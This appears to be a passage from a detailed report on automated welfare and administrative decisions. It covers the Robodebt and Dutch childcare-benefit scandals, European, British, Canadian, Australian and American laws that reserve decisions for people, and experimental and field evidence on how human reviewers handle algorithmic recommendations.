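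Officials could have applied the same unlawful method by hand, but thousands of them would have had to see that a person had reported no income and send the demand anyway. Some would probably have objected, like the invented officials told to collect debts from people in hospital.

In 2023 a royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and linked it to at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. Two of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) deal directly with automated decisions. The commission recommended that agencies that automate decisions offer a clear route to review, explain the process in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.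 It also recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit such systems.

The commission also recommended that managers offer more face-to-face help and consult frontline staff when designing programs. It wanted staff to contact a recipient before removing a marker of vulnerability from her file, and the agency to remove any feature that lets such markers expire automatically.

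Compensating people took much longer than raising the debts had. In a first settlement in 2020, the government agreed to refund more than $720 million, drop $400 million in demands and pay $112 million in compensation. The plaintiffs appealed after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million (Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*). About 125,000 people had registered for a share, SBS reports, which works out at $3,800 each on average. In September the government was preparing a law to exempt these payments from tax and income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Without the exemption, the payments could have reduced some recipients' benefits.

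### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, an algorithm selected many of the parents harmed by childcare benefit recoveries, but much of the harm came from the law and the way officials applied it. The tax authority paid parents the benefit in advance, and they had to cover the rest of the cost themselves. For years the authority held that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit. If childcare cost €10,000 a year, the benefit covered €9,000 and a mother could show payments of only €800 towards the remaining €1,000, the authority would reclaim all €9,000.

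The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. The law also had no general hardship clause until parliament added one in 2020. Bovens and Zouridis had recommended such clauses in 2002 to protect people from what they called digital rigidity, but in this case the rigidity came from the statute and the way judges read it.

The tax authority also used a self-learning model to select applications for staff to examine. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model gave people without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. The official who examined a selected application started from the suspicion that something was wrong, but wasn't told why the model had selected it and so couldn't judge whether the suspicion was reasonable.

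Officials added harshness of their own by stopping the benefits of whole groups of parents because they suspected the childcare agency the parents had used. They also refused affordable repayment plans to parents they classed as deliberately or grossly negligent. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, warned her superiors in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly in one such group of cases, but they didn't act on her advice. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that parliament, the government and the courts had all failed the parents. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Tens of thousands of parents have since been recognised as victims.

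Without the model, the authority would have investigated different people, and probably fewer immigrants. But it would still have asked a mother who was €200 short to pay €9,000. Australian officials would have reached the right answer by following the law, but in the Netherlands somebody had to question the accepted reading of the law, and the caseworkers and judges who could have done so mostly didn't. Keeping people in charge of decisions therefore protects claimants only if those people are allowed and willing to depart from a rule that produces absurd results.

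### What automation can do for claimants

Both scandals involved governments trying to recover money. Automation often looks better when an office is trying to pay people. In Trelleborg, applicants get an answer within a few days, and a quick answer can help someone with rent due more than a carefully considered one that arrives next month.

Equal treatment is the other obvious gain, since a program will not give a girl a smaller grant because she can sew. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system covered the whole decision. Most of the errors occurred where the system covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too much. Automation can also protect claimants when a government cuts experienced staff. In Australia, early benefits software prevented some of the worst mistakes during such cuts, according to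 the chapter on the welfare state in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's volume. The chapter concludes that "automation as such has not been the issue".

Applying one formula to everyone doesn't guarantee fairness. A Flemish tool that predicts long-term unemployment was 2.6 times as likely to wrongly class a jobseeker as high-risk if she was born abroad. The error may help her if a high score gets her a place on a good training course, but it harms her if the score leads to compulsory meetings and threats to her unemployment benefit. Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia use such tools but leave the final decision to caseworkers, while Australia gives caseworkers little scope to override the result.

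Some governments pay benefits that nobody has applied for. Since 2015, Austria has used its birth register to start paying family allowance to most new parents without an application. Estonia has done something similar since 2019, but its agency sends parents an offer, which they accept online. People who don't know what they are entitled to, or who find the forms too difficult, gain the most. A mother who has the money can stay at home another month, or pay for childcare and go back to work. This is one of the few cases in which automation plainly increases the number of choices in von Foerster's sense, and the Estonian version also lets her refuse the benefit.

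Automatic payment works because the facts that matter, such as a birth and an address, are already in a register. Parents whose child was born abroad may still need an official. Automatic payments can also turn into debts if the register is wrong. The Dutch childcare benefit was also an advance, so any government that pays people without being asked needs a lenient rule for recovering the money.

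### Deployments and disputes in 2025 and 2026

Australia has had further trouble with automated welfare decisions since Robodebt. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that agencies had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 to create a discretion, so that somebody had to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but nobody updated the software, and it kept cancelling payments without anyone exercising that discretion.

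A second Australian dispute concerns support for disabled people. In 2021 the responsible agency proposed to score applicants with standard assessment tools and give each of them one of 400 template budgets. This was partly meant to help people who couldn't afford good medical reports, but critics called it "robo-planning" and the agency shelved it. The idea has since come back in another form. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that the agency planned to generate support plans by computer and that staff would have no discretion to change them.

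The Guardian reported in January 2025 that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had dropped several AI prototypes, including one meant to help staff steer jobseekers into work. The department was already using AI to read claimants' letters and pick out vulnerable people who needed help quickly. Many British social workers now use language models to turn recorded conversations into case notes. In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported that some of these notes contained things nobody had said. One note mentioned suicidal thoughts that the client had never expressed.

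American agencies have brought AI closer to decisions on individual cases. In 2024 Nevada signed a contract with Google for a language model that drafts rulings from the transcripts of unemployment appeals for a human referee to check. In January 2026 Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to help judge whether certain treatments are necessary. Only a clinician can issue a refusal, but the companies earn a share of the money they save. The people who wrote that payment rule may have influenced the outcomes as much as the software's designers.

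Language models could fix part of what went wrong in earlier automation. Older programs need a box for every relevant fact, and they ignore whatever doesn't fit one. A language model can read a letter in which a woman explains, in her own words, that she missed a deadline because her brother was in hospital. If the model passes her explanation on to an official, the official may be able to use discretion more often than when a form left no room for such explanations.

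An official who reads a model's summary of a letter depends on the model to pick out what matters, and nobody knows very precisely how people do that themselves. *Detective Work and Invisible Assessments* (Volckmar-Eeg and Andresen, 2025) points out that researchers know little about how caseworkers get from the information they receive to an assessment, even as welfare agencies look into automated support for that step. A caseworker who reads the whole letter may stop at the mention of a sick brother and phone to ask who is looking after him now. If the summary says only "missed deadline, family illness", she has less reason to call.

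## Laws that reserve decisions for people

Some legislators have tried to keep people involved in official decisions by excluding particular kinds of question from automation, and others by restricting automation in general but listing exceptions. The UK now allows most automated decisions as long as the person affected can get a human to review the decision, while Canada and the EU's AI Act impose stricter duties where a decision could do more harm. These laws deal with decisions about individuals, so they are relevant to the income question and the waiver question. With one French exception, they leave the rule question to constitutions, which already settle who may make law.

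### Excluding a kind of question

German law comes closest to reserving decisions for people when they involve discretion. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017 and reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a decision fully automatically only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". A margin of assessment is latitude to judge whether a vague legal condition is met, and courts review that judgement only in part. The usual example is an examiner's mark.

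Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* contains a typical permission. It lets regional broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices automatically, but only where they have no discretion or margin of assessment. Every household pays the same fee, so most notices require little judgement.

A German benefits office, however, would work under a different provision, section 31a of Book X of the Social Code. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, points out that tax law and social-benefits law have their own rules, which allow full automation unless something about the case gives a reason for an official to handle it. These rules don't mention discretion, and the authority chooses whether to automate. Section 31a also requires the office to consider relevant facts that a person reports and that the automatic procedure would miss.

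Under that provision, a program could decide the income question for most claimants. If the woman wrote that one of the payslips belonged to somebody with the same name, an official would have to check. The waiver question would nearly always need an official too, because German jobcentres may waive a claim only if collecting it would be unfair in the circumstances of the individual case. But the office has to know that such circumstances exist, and a debtor who is too ill to answer letters gives it no obvious reason to open her file. In practice, a software filter may determine which files officials open.

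Some German scholars would allow automation even where an authority has discretion, unless special circumstances might matter in the case. This is sensible for a uniform late-payment surcharge, where the authority can decide once how to use its discretion. Automation would not work well for hardship waivers, which exist to account for special circumstances.

The German exclusion also has a gap where a law requires judgement but gives no discretion. Broadcasters must exempt a household from the fee in cases of special hardship. The word "must" leaves them no discretion, and they usually have no margin of assessment either, because German courts normally review vague terms like "hardship" in full. Read literally, the broadcasters' provision would therefore allow them to automate decisions about who suffers special hardship. The gap arises because the test depends on whether the authority or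 the court has the last word, not on how much judgement the decision requires.

Since 1978, French law has barred judges from basing a ruling that assesses someone's behaviour on automated processing that evaluates their personality. In June 2018, the Constitutional Council set a different limit for administrative decisions when it reviewed a law that let authorities take more individual decisions by algorithm alone. Senators had objected that officials would give up their power to assess individual situations, and that some algorithms could rewrite their own rules.

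The Council upheld the law, relying on these safeguards:

- The authority must tell the person that an algorithm made the decision and, on request, explain its main features. If it can't do so without revealing protected secrets, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which may not then rely on the algorithm alone.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as data about health.
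- The authority must master the system well enough to explain in detail, and in intelligible form, how it treated that person's case.

The Council concluded from the last condition that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules unless the authority controls and validates the changes. If a program changed its own definition of hardship, for example, that would be a change of policy, and an official would have to approve it.

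The benefits office would break this condition if it retrained its program every night and used the new version in the morning. It would apparently meet the condition if it froze the program and had a manager sign off each new version, even if she saw only a page of accuracy figures. With a learned model, the duty to explain the decision is therefore harder to meet than this condition. The ban on using health data could also rule out the program for most hardship cases, since illness is one of the most common grounds for hardship.

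In 2023 the Council considered human control again when it reviewed an experiment with algorithms that analyse video from large events, including the Paris Olympics. Pomahač (2024) reports in *Artificial Public Administration* that the Council accepted the experiment in principle because the legislature had kept the algorithms permanently under human control. Because the algorithms made no decisions about individuals, the people in the images had almost no right to an explanation. The law only required the authorities to tell the public in advance that algorithms would analyse the images, and it allowed exceptions.

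### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to companies as well as public offices. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by EU or national law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards, but the article does not list them.

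The public office in the example would almost always need the exception for decisions authorised by law, because a benefit is not a contract and a claimant who needs the money can hardly consent freely. Article 22 therefore largely leaves the choice on the income and waiver questions to national legislatures. Germany, for example, made its choice in section 31a. The EU Court can still review whether a national law's safeguards are adequate.

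The weak point of Article 22 is the word "solely". A bank could refuse everyone with a low credit score and argue that its clerk had decided, while the agency that produced the score could argue that it had decided nothing. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected the agency's argument in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman had been unable to get a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The EU Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank would be unable to explain the score, and the agency, which could explain it, would have no duty to do so. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

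Suppose the benefits office has a program that scores every debtor's hardship, and officials refuse 490 of the 500 requests with low scores. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the program probably made those decisions, even though an official signed every letter. The case concerned contracts, but the gap in legal protection that worried the Court would be just as large in a public office. The ruling might even help debtors whose cases the program never passes to an official, at least when losing a waiver affects them significantly. If a low score means that nobody opens a file, the score has determined the outcome. The ruling leaves unclear how often officials must depart from a score before they no longer draw strongly on it. If they granted 100 of the 500 requests, a court would have to look at how they decided the other 400.

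A second ruling, from February 2025, concerns what people can learn about such decisions. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula isn't enough, because most people can't use it. The company could, for example, show how far different data would have changed the result. If it claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

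A good explanation for the woman with the debt might be that the program would have flagged her for a waiver if her savings had been $300 lower. She could check that figure against her bank statement. She still wouldn't know why the office set the threshold there, and the ruling gives her no right to make the office justify it.

#### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objected that the text turned a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken the same decision. Regulators had read "necessary" more strictly, so a lender with an equally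 effective and less intrusive method could not call automation necessary.

Member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, resisted the first change but kept most of the second. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the revised text preserved the prohibition and its limited exemptions. In June, the draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) moved the point about contracts into a recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts but is not a rule. According to this recital, the fact that a human could also decide "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing".

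The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026, as the date of its *Digital rulebook* (2026) shows. Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament also has a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form in December 2026.

Liberties, a civil-liberties campaign group, lists automated welfare among its worries about the package and cites the Dutch benefits scandal. The change for contracts would matter more to someone applying for a loan or a phone contract than to a benefits claimant. A benefits office would still need a law authorising its program, and the quality of that law would matter far more to claimants than the recital. Turning Article 22 into a permission would have been a greater concern for claimants, because judges tend to read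 exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

### Permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since made roughly the change that EU governments resisted. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now automate most decisions that significantly affect people, on almost any lawful ground, but it must tell them about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

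Decisions that use sensitive data are still more tightly restricted. An office that wanted a program to consider the woman's illness would need her explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or a law that requires or authorises the decision. This makes sense as privacy law, but for waivers it gives an office in a hurry a reason to build a cruder program that ignores illness, because fewer restrictions apply to it.

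The British approach could work well for the income question, because most calculations would be right and the woman could get a person to correct a mistake. But she has to notice the mistake and write in, and the Act does not require the office to stop collecting while it checks. Tribunals corrected very few of Robodebt's errors.

The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which is better than treating any click of a button as human involvement. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was based on profiling. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. A government that needed to clear a backlog could use that power to declare a brief check sufficient.

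English judges protected discretion long before these statutes. In the 1960s the Board of Trade had discretion to pay investment grants, and it refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in 1970 that an authority may adopt a policy as precise as a rule, provided it is, in Lord Reid's words, "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". An office would fail this test if it let a program refuse waivers and gave applicants no way to raise unusual circumstances, even if data-protection law allowed it. Lord Reid presumably assumed that listening requires a person. A language model can at least read a letter with something new in it, so courts may one day have to decide whether that is enough.

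Swedish law has hardly any conditions on automating official decisions. Since 2018, its Administrative Procedure Act has listed automation as one of the ways an authority can make decisions. Municipalities got clear authority to automate decisions only in 2022, years after Trelleborg had started doing so.

Australia permits automated decisions through many separate statutes. Like the student-assistance law, they typically treat a program's output as the decision of a named official. Pintarich, a 2018 Federal Court case, shows why such a clause can protect the public. The tax office had sent a man with a large tax debt a computer-generated letter indicating that a lump sum would clear the debt, including interest. He paid the lump sum, but the tax office then demanded the interest, and an official explained that he had never decided to cancel it. Two of the three judges agreed with the tax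 office. They held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and that nobody had gone through one.

The majority's definition literally reserves decisions for people, and it left the taxpayer worse off. The dissenting judge replied that the old idea of a decision, as something a person first reaches in her head, no longer fits automated systems. If the benefits office sent the woman an automated letter waiving her debt, she would be much better off in a country that treated the letter as binding.

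The Australian government is planning a general framework for automated decisions in response to the royal commission on Robodebt, and consulted on it in late 2024 and early 2025. A narrower duty takes effect on 10 December 2026, when federal agencies and many companies must start describing in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that programs make or substantially help to make. The public will learn from these policies that a program exists, but a claimant will still have to find out whether it made a mistake about her.

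### Duties graded by impact

Canada's federal government grades automated systems by the harm they could do. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, a department must fill in a published questionnaire before it uses a system. The answers give the system a score and place it at one of four levels.

| Level | Expected impact | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|
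| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high and permanent | A person |

Higher levels also bring stricter duties on matters such as outside review and explanation. The directive covers systems that only assist an official as well as those that replace one, so a department can't avoid it by having someone sign automated decisions. Both the German and EU approaches leave that loophole open.

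The Canadian questionnaire sorts decisions by their impact, whereas section 35a sorts them by whether they involve discretion. Section 35a would keep a machine from deciding a discretionary waiver of $20, but it would treat debts of $20 and $20,000 the same if calculating them involved no discretion. The Canadian questionnaire would move a program that could create ruinous debts towards level III, even if the program only did arithmetic. That might have put human decision-makers back into a scheme like Robodebt.

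An office must choose a single level for each system, even if the program handles debts from $60 to $30,000. If it bases that level on an average case, it may overlook the most serious ones. Departments also score their own systems, though they have to publish the result. A project that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards has its impact score reduced by 15%. The line between levels II and III is 50%, so a waiver program with a raw score of 56% would drop to 47.6% and fall to level II. The office could therefore avoid the requirement to have a person decide by promising enough testing and consultation.

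The directive is internal government policy, so a debtor who thought the office had ignored it would have to challenge the decision in her case under ordinary administrative law.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also applies its main duties to "high-risk" uses. These include AI systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The program in the example would clearly be covered. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and disregard or override it, and they must stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much. The office must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

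None of this requires a person to make the decision. An official who can stop a program that decides 10,000 waivers may satisfy Article 14 without reading one file. The Act comes closer to requiring individual checks only for certain systems that identify people at a distance, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The Act's definition of AI leaves another gap, because it is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people. A program that divided annual income by 26, as Robodebt's did, would probably fall outside it. Providers can also avoid the high-risk category for a system that does a narrow preparatory task, such as sorting a debtor's letters by date. This exemption does not apply if the system profiles individuals, which scoring a debtor's hardship would normally involve.

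The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, the EU postponed the duties for listed uses such as benefits from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules will apply from 2 August 2028. Member states confirmed the compromise in May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that the changes were adopted on 29 June and have been in force since July. Digital Policy Alert notes that the May agreement also set fixed dates for people's right under Article 26(11) to know when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them. Until then, a claimant in the EU must rely mainly on Article 22 and her national law.

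### When the human role is nominal

Most of these laws give less protection once a person takes part in the decision. An office therefore has an incentive to add an official, even one who changes nothing. An official who signs 300 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each, including the time to open the file. If the law counts these as human decisions, the people refused may lose the right to contest an automated decision and still not get a careful human one.

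European data-protection regulators warn in their guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR that an organisation can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

A Dutch court applied this idea to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees in Kraków had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't established the employees' qualifications, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The drivers won on this point because the court expected Uber to prove that the review was real, which a driver on his own could not have disproved without knowing what the employees in Kraków did with his file.

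California banned AI-only firing decisions in September 2026, a year after its governor vetoed a broader bill on automated management. The ban addresses much the same situation as the Uber case, and its effect will depend largely on how much human involvement keeps a decision from counting as "AI-only". If a supervisor can simply approve a list of names without reading the reasons, employers will need to change very little.

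The state's privacy regulator has written a stricter test for consumer and employment decisions, and businesses must comply with it from January 2027. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The official with 90 seconds has the authority and may have the knowledge, but she could hardly do the analysis. The test still depends on what she does, so somebody would have to inspect the office's records to apply it.

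In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American scholar Ben Green makes a more basic objection. He examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe and leave officials to take the blame for errors they failed to catch. If he is right, stricter wording about "meaningful" involvement would not help, because a conscientious official with plenty of time might still miss the errors. Green would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all for that decision and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee it in the way the law assumes.

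## What human reviewers do with a machine's recommendation

A reviewer can improve a decision only if she notices that the program's output is wrong and has the grounds and the time to change it. She also has to leave correct outputs alone. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires overseers who can understand a system and override it, but an official who can do both can still do harm by overriding correct outputs.

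### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

Suppose the benefits office's program answers the income question in 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. An official checks every case and catches 40% of the errors, but she also overrides 3% of the correct results. She removes 20 errors and adds 28 or 29 (3% of 950), so the office makes more mistakes than if nobody had checked.

Let *e* be the share of cases the program gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the official catches, and *w* the share of correct results that she spoils. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

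*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

With *e* at 5% and *c* at 40%, *w* has to be below about 2.1%. The table shows how the same official would affect a worse program and a better one.

| Program's errors per 1,000 cases | Errors she removes | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 35.7 |

The reviewer helps a great deal with the worst program but more than triples the errors of the best one. To be useful with the best program, she would have to change fewer than about 1 in 250 correct results to wrong ones.

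Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. If the 20 she catches are demands for money that people never owed, and the 28 or 29 she adds are small debts that the office fails to collect, her work may still be worthwhile. The calculation also works only if every case has a right answer. If the program waives half a debt and the official changes that to a full waiver, she may have neither caught an error nor made one. Most research on reviewers uses tasks with checkable answers, so it is a better guide to the income question than the waiver question.

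### Experiments before 2025

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system instead of looking for evidence that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two kinds of error it causes. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when an official never opens the file of a debtor with a low hardship score. In a commission error, the person acts on bad advice despite evidence against it. People can also have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, and ignore good advice after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks with a knowable answer, like flying a plane or diagnosing a fault, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do.

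In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 554 online workers to estimate how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's estimate. Those who saw it did better than those who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. They also couldn't tell how accurate the algorithm was. When they departed from its estimates, they tended to go higher for Black defendants and lower for White ones.

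Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert who gives the same advice. In three Dutch experiments, participants made a decision about a teacher's job after reading a prediction of the teacher's performance. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm. In the second experiment, with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, which the researchers call selective adherence. This effect did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement may not last as people forget the scandal.

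The European Commission's research service ran a larger test of whether reviewers stop a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game in which they could return borrowed money. Then 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks chose between pairs of these people as employees or borrowers. Some of the professionals chose alone. Others got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those advised by the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

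The professionals followed both AIs equally often. Without advice, they had slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Even when the AI clearly rated one candidate higher, they chose that candidate only about 55% of the time. A company that saw its staff reject nearly half of the AI's advice might conclude that its human oversight was working well, even though the AI's bias was still affecting their decisions.

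The stakes in this experiment were a few euros, and a real recruiter knows more about applicants than six characteristics. But in interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 of the professionals raised problems that a real employer would also face. They saw their role as representing their employer, even where its interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

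*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. The combination tended to do better than either when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the table above, in which the official's value depends on how good the program is. MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers work, adds that combinations were more promising for creating content, but a benefits decision is not that kind of task.

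Explaining the system to reviewers may not help them catch its mistakes. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. In one experiment, explanations had this effect even though they had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine similarly report that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after receiving an explanation of the algorithm.

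A recommendation can also change what a person pays attention to. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other factors. This matters more for the waiver question than the results on accuracy do. If the office's program shows each debtor's chance of defaulting, officials may start to think mostly about repayment and less about illness, even though no one decided that illness should count for less.

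### Reviewers at work

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, and the group determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but official figures showed they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish rights group that studied the scheme, found that clerks were short of time and worried about having to justify changes to their superiors. The low figure alone doesn't prove that clerks weren't paying attention, because careful clerks would also rarely change the results of an excellent program. But this program sorted people using 24 simple questions, so it is hard to believe it was right more than 99% of the time. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018, and the government abandoned it the following year.

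In the United States, immigration officers kept deferring to a risk tool after the government changed it in June 2017 so that it no longer recommended releasing anyone. Officers received many more recommendations to detain, but became only slightly more likely to override one. Their supervisors, who reviewed the officers' decisions, became more likely to overrule officers who released someone.

American bail judges override recommendations much more often. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges departed from a risk tool's recommendation to release or detain in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants the tool recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

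A judge who releases more people will have more missed court dates and new arrests for that reason alone. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. As in the New York bail study, they had to estimate how detained people would have behaved. They based their estimates on the records of judges who released nearly everyone.

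By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by overriding it at random. Overall, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The successful judges overrode the recommendation about as often as the others and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have used better information. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also gave too much weight to an address in another state. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain unrelated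 low-risk defendants.

These results make it harder to use override rates as a test of human involvement. European and British regulators warn that if people agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. But in this city, good and bad judges overrode the system at similar rates, so that test would not have distinguished them. The city also couldn't simply reserve the power to override for the best 10% of judges, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify most of them. By law, judges there could consider only the risk of misconduct, whereas an official deciding on hardship has several things to weigh. She could have good reasons to depart from a prediction of default, and a comparison like this study's would count those decisions as mistakes.

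The best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016 a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. One part of the tool scores the chance that a child will end up in care. If that score is 18 or more, staff must open an investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception.

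For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong, often because database queries returned zero instead of the correct value. De-Arteaga and her colleagues later recalculated the scores and checked what staff had done in 11,802 cases. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Social workers who visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest, which suggests that staff were right to worry about the families with understated scores.

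Staff were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the families the tool put in the top group, and 57% of those it put there by mistake. For most of the families put there by mistake, either the fault made no difference to the outcome or staff failed to correct it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still see the original records and had learned the job before the tool arrived. They don't know whether people hired later would do as well. The errors were probably also easier to catch because they were in the tool's input data. If the tool counts a family's three earlier investigations as zero, staff can find the mistake by checking the records, but that check won't help if the tool counts them correctly and gives them the wrong weight.

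### Language models and agents

Most of those studies used simple scores. A language model gives its recommendation in fluent prose with reasons, which may be more persuasive. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% for their diagnoses, and the others scored 85%.

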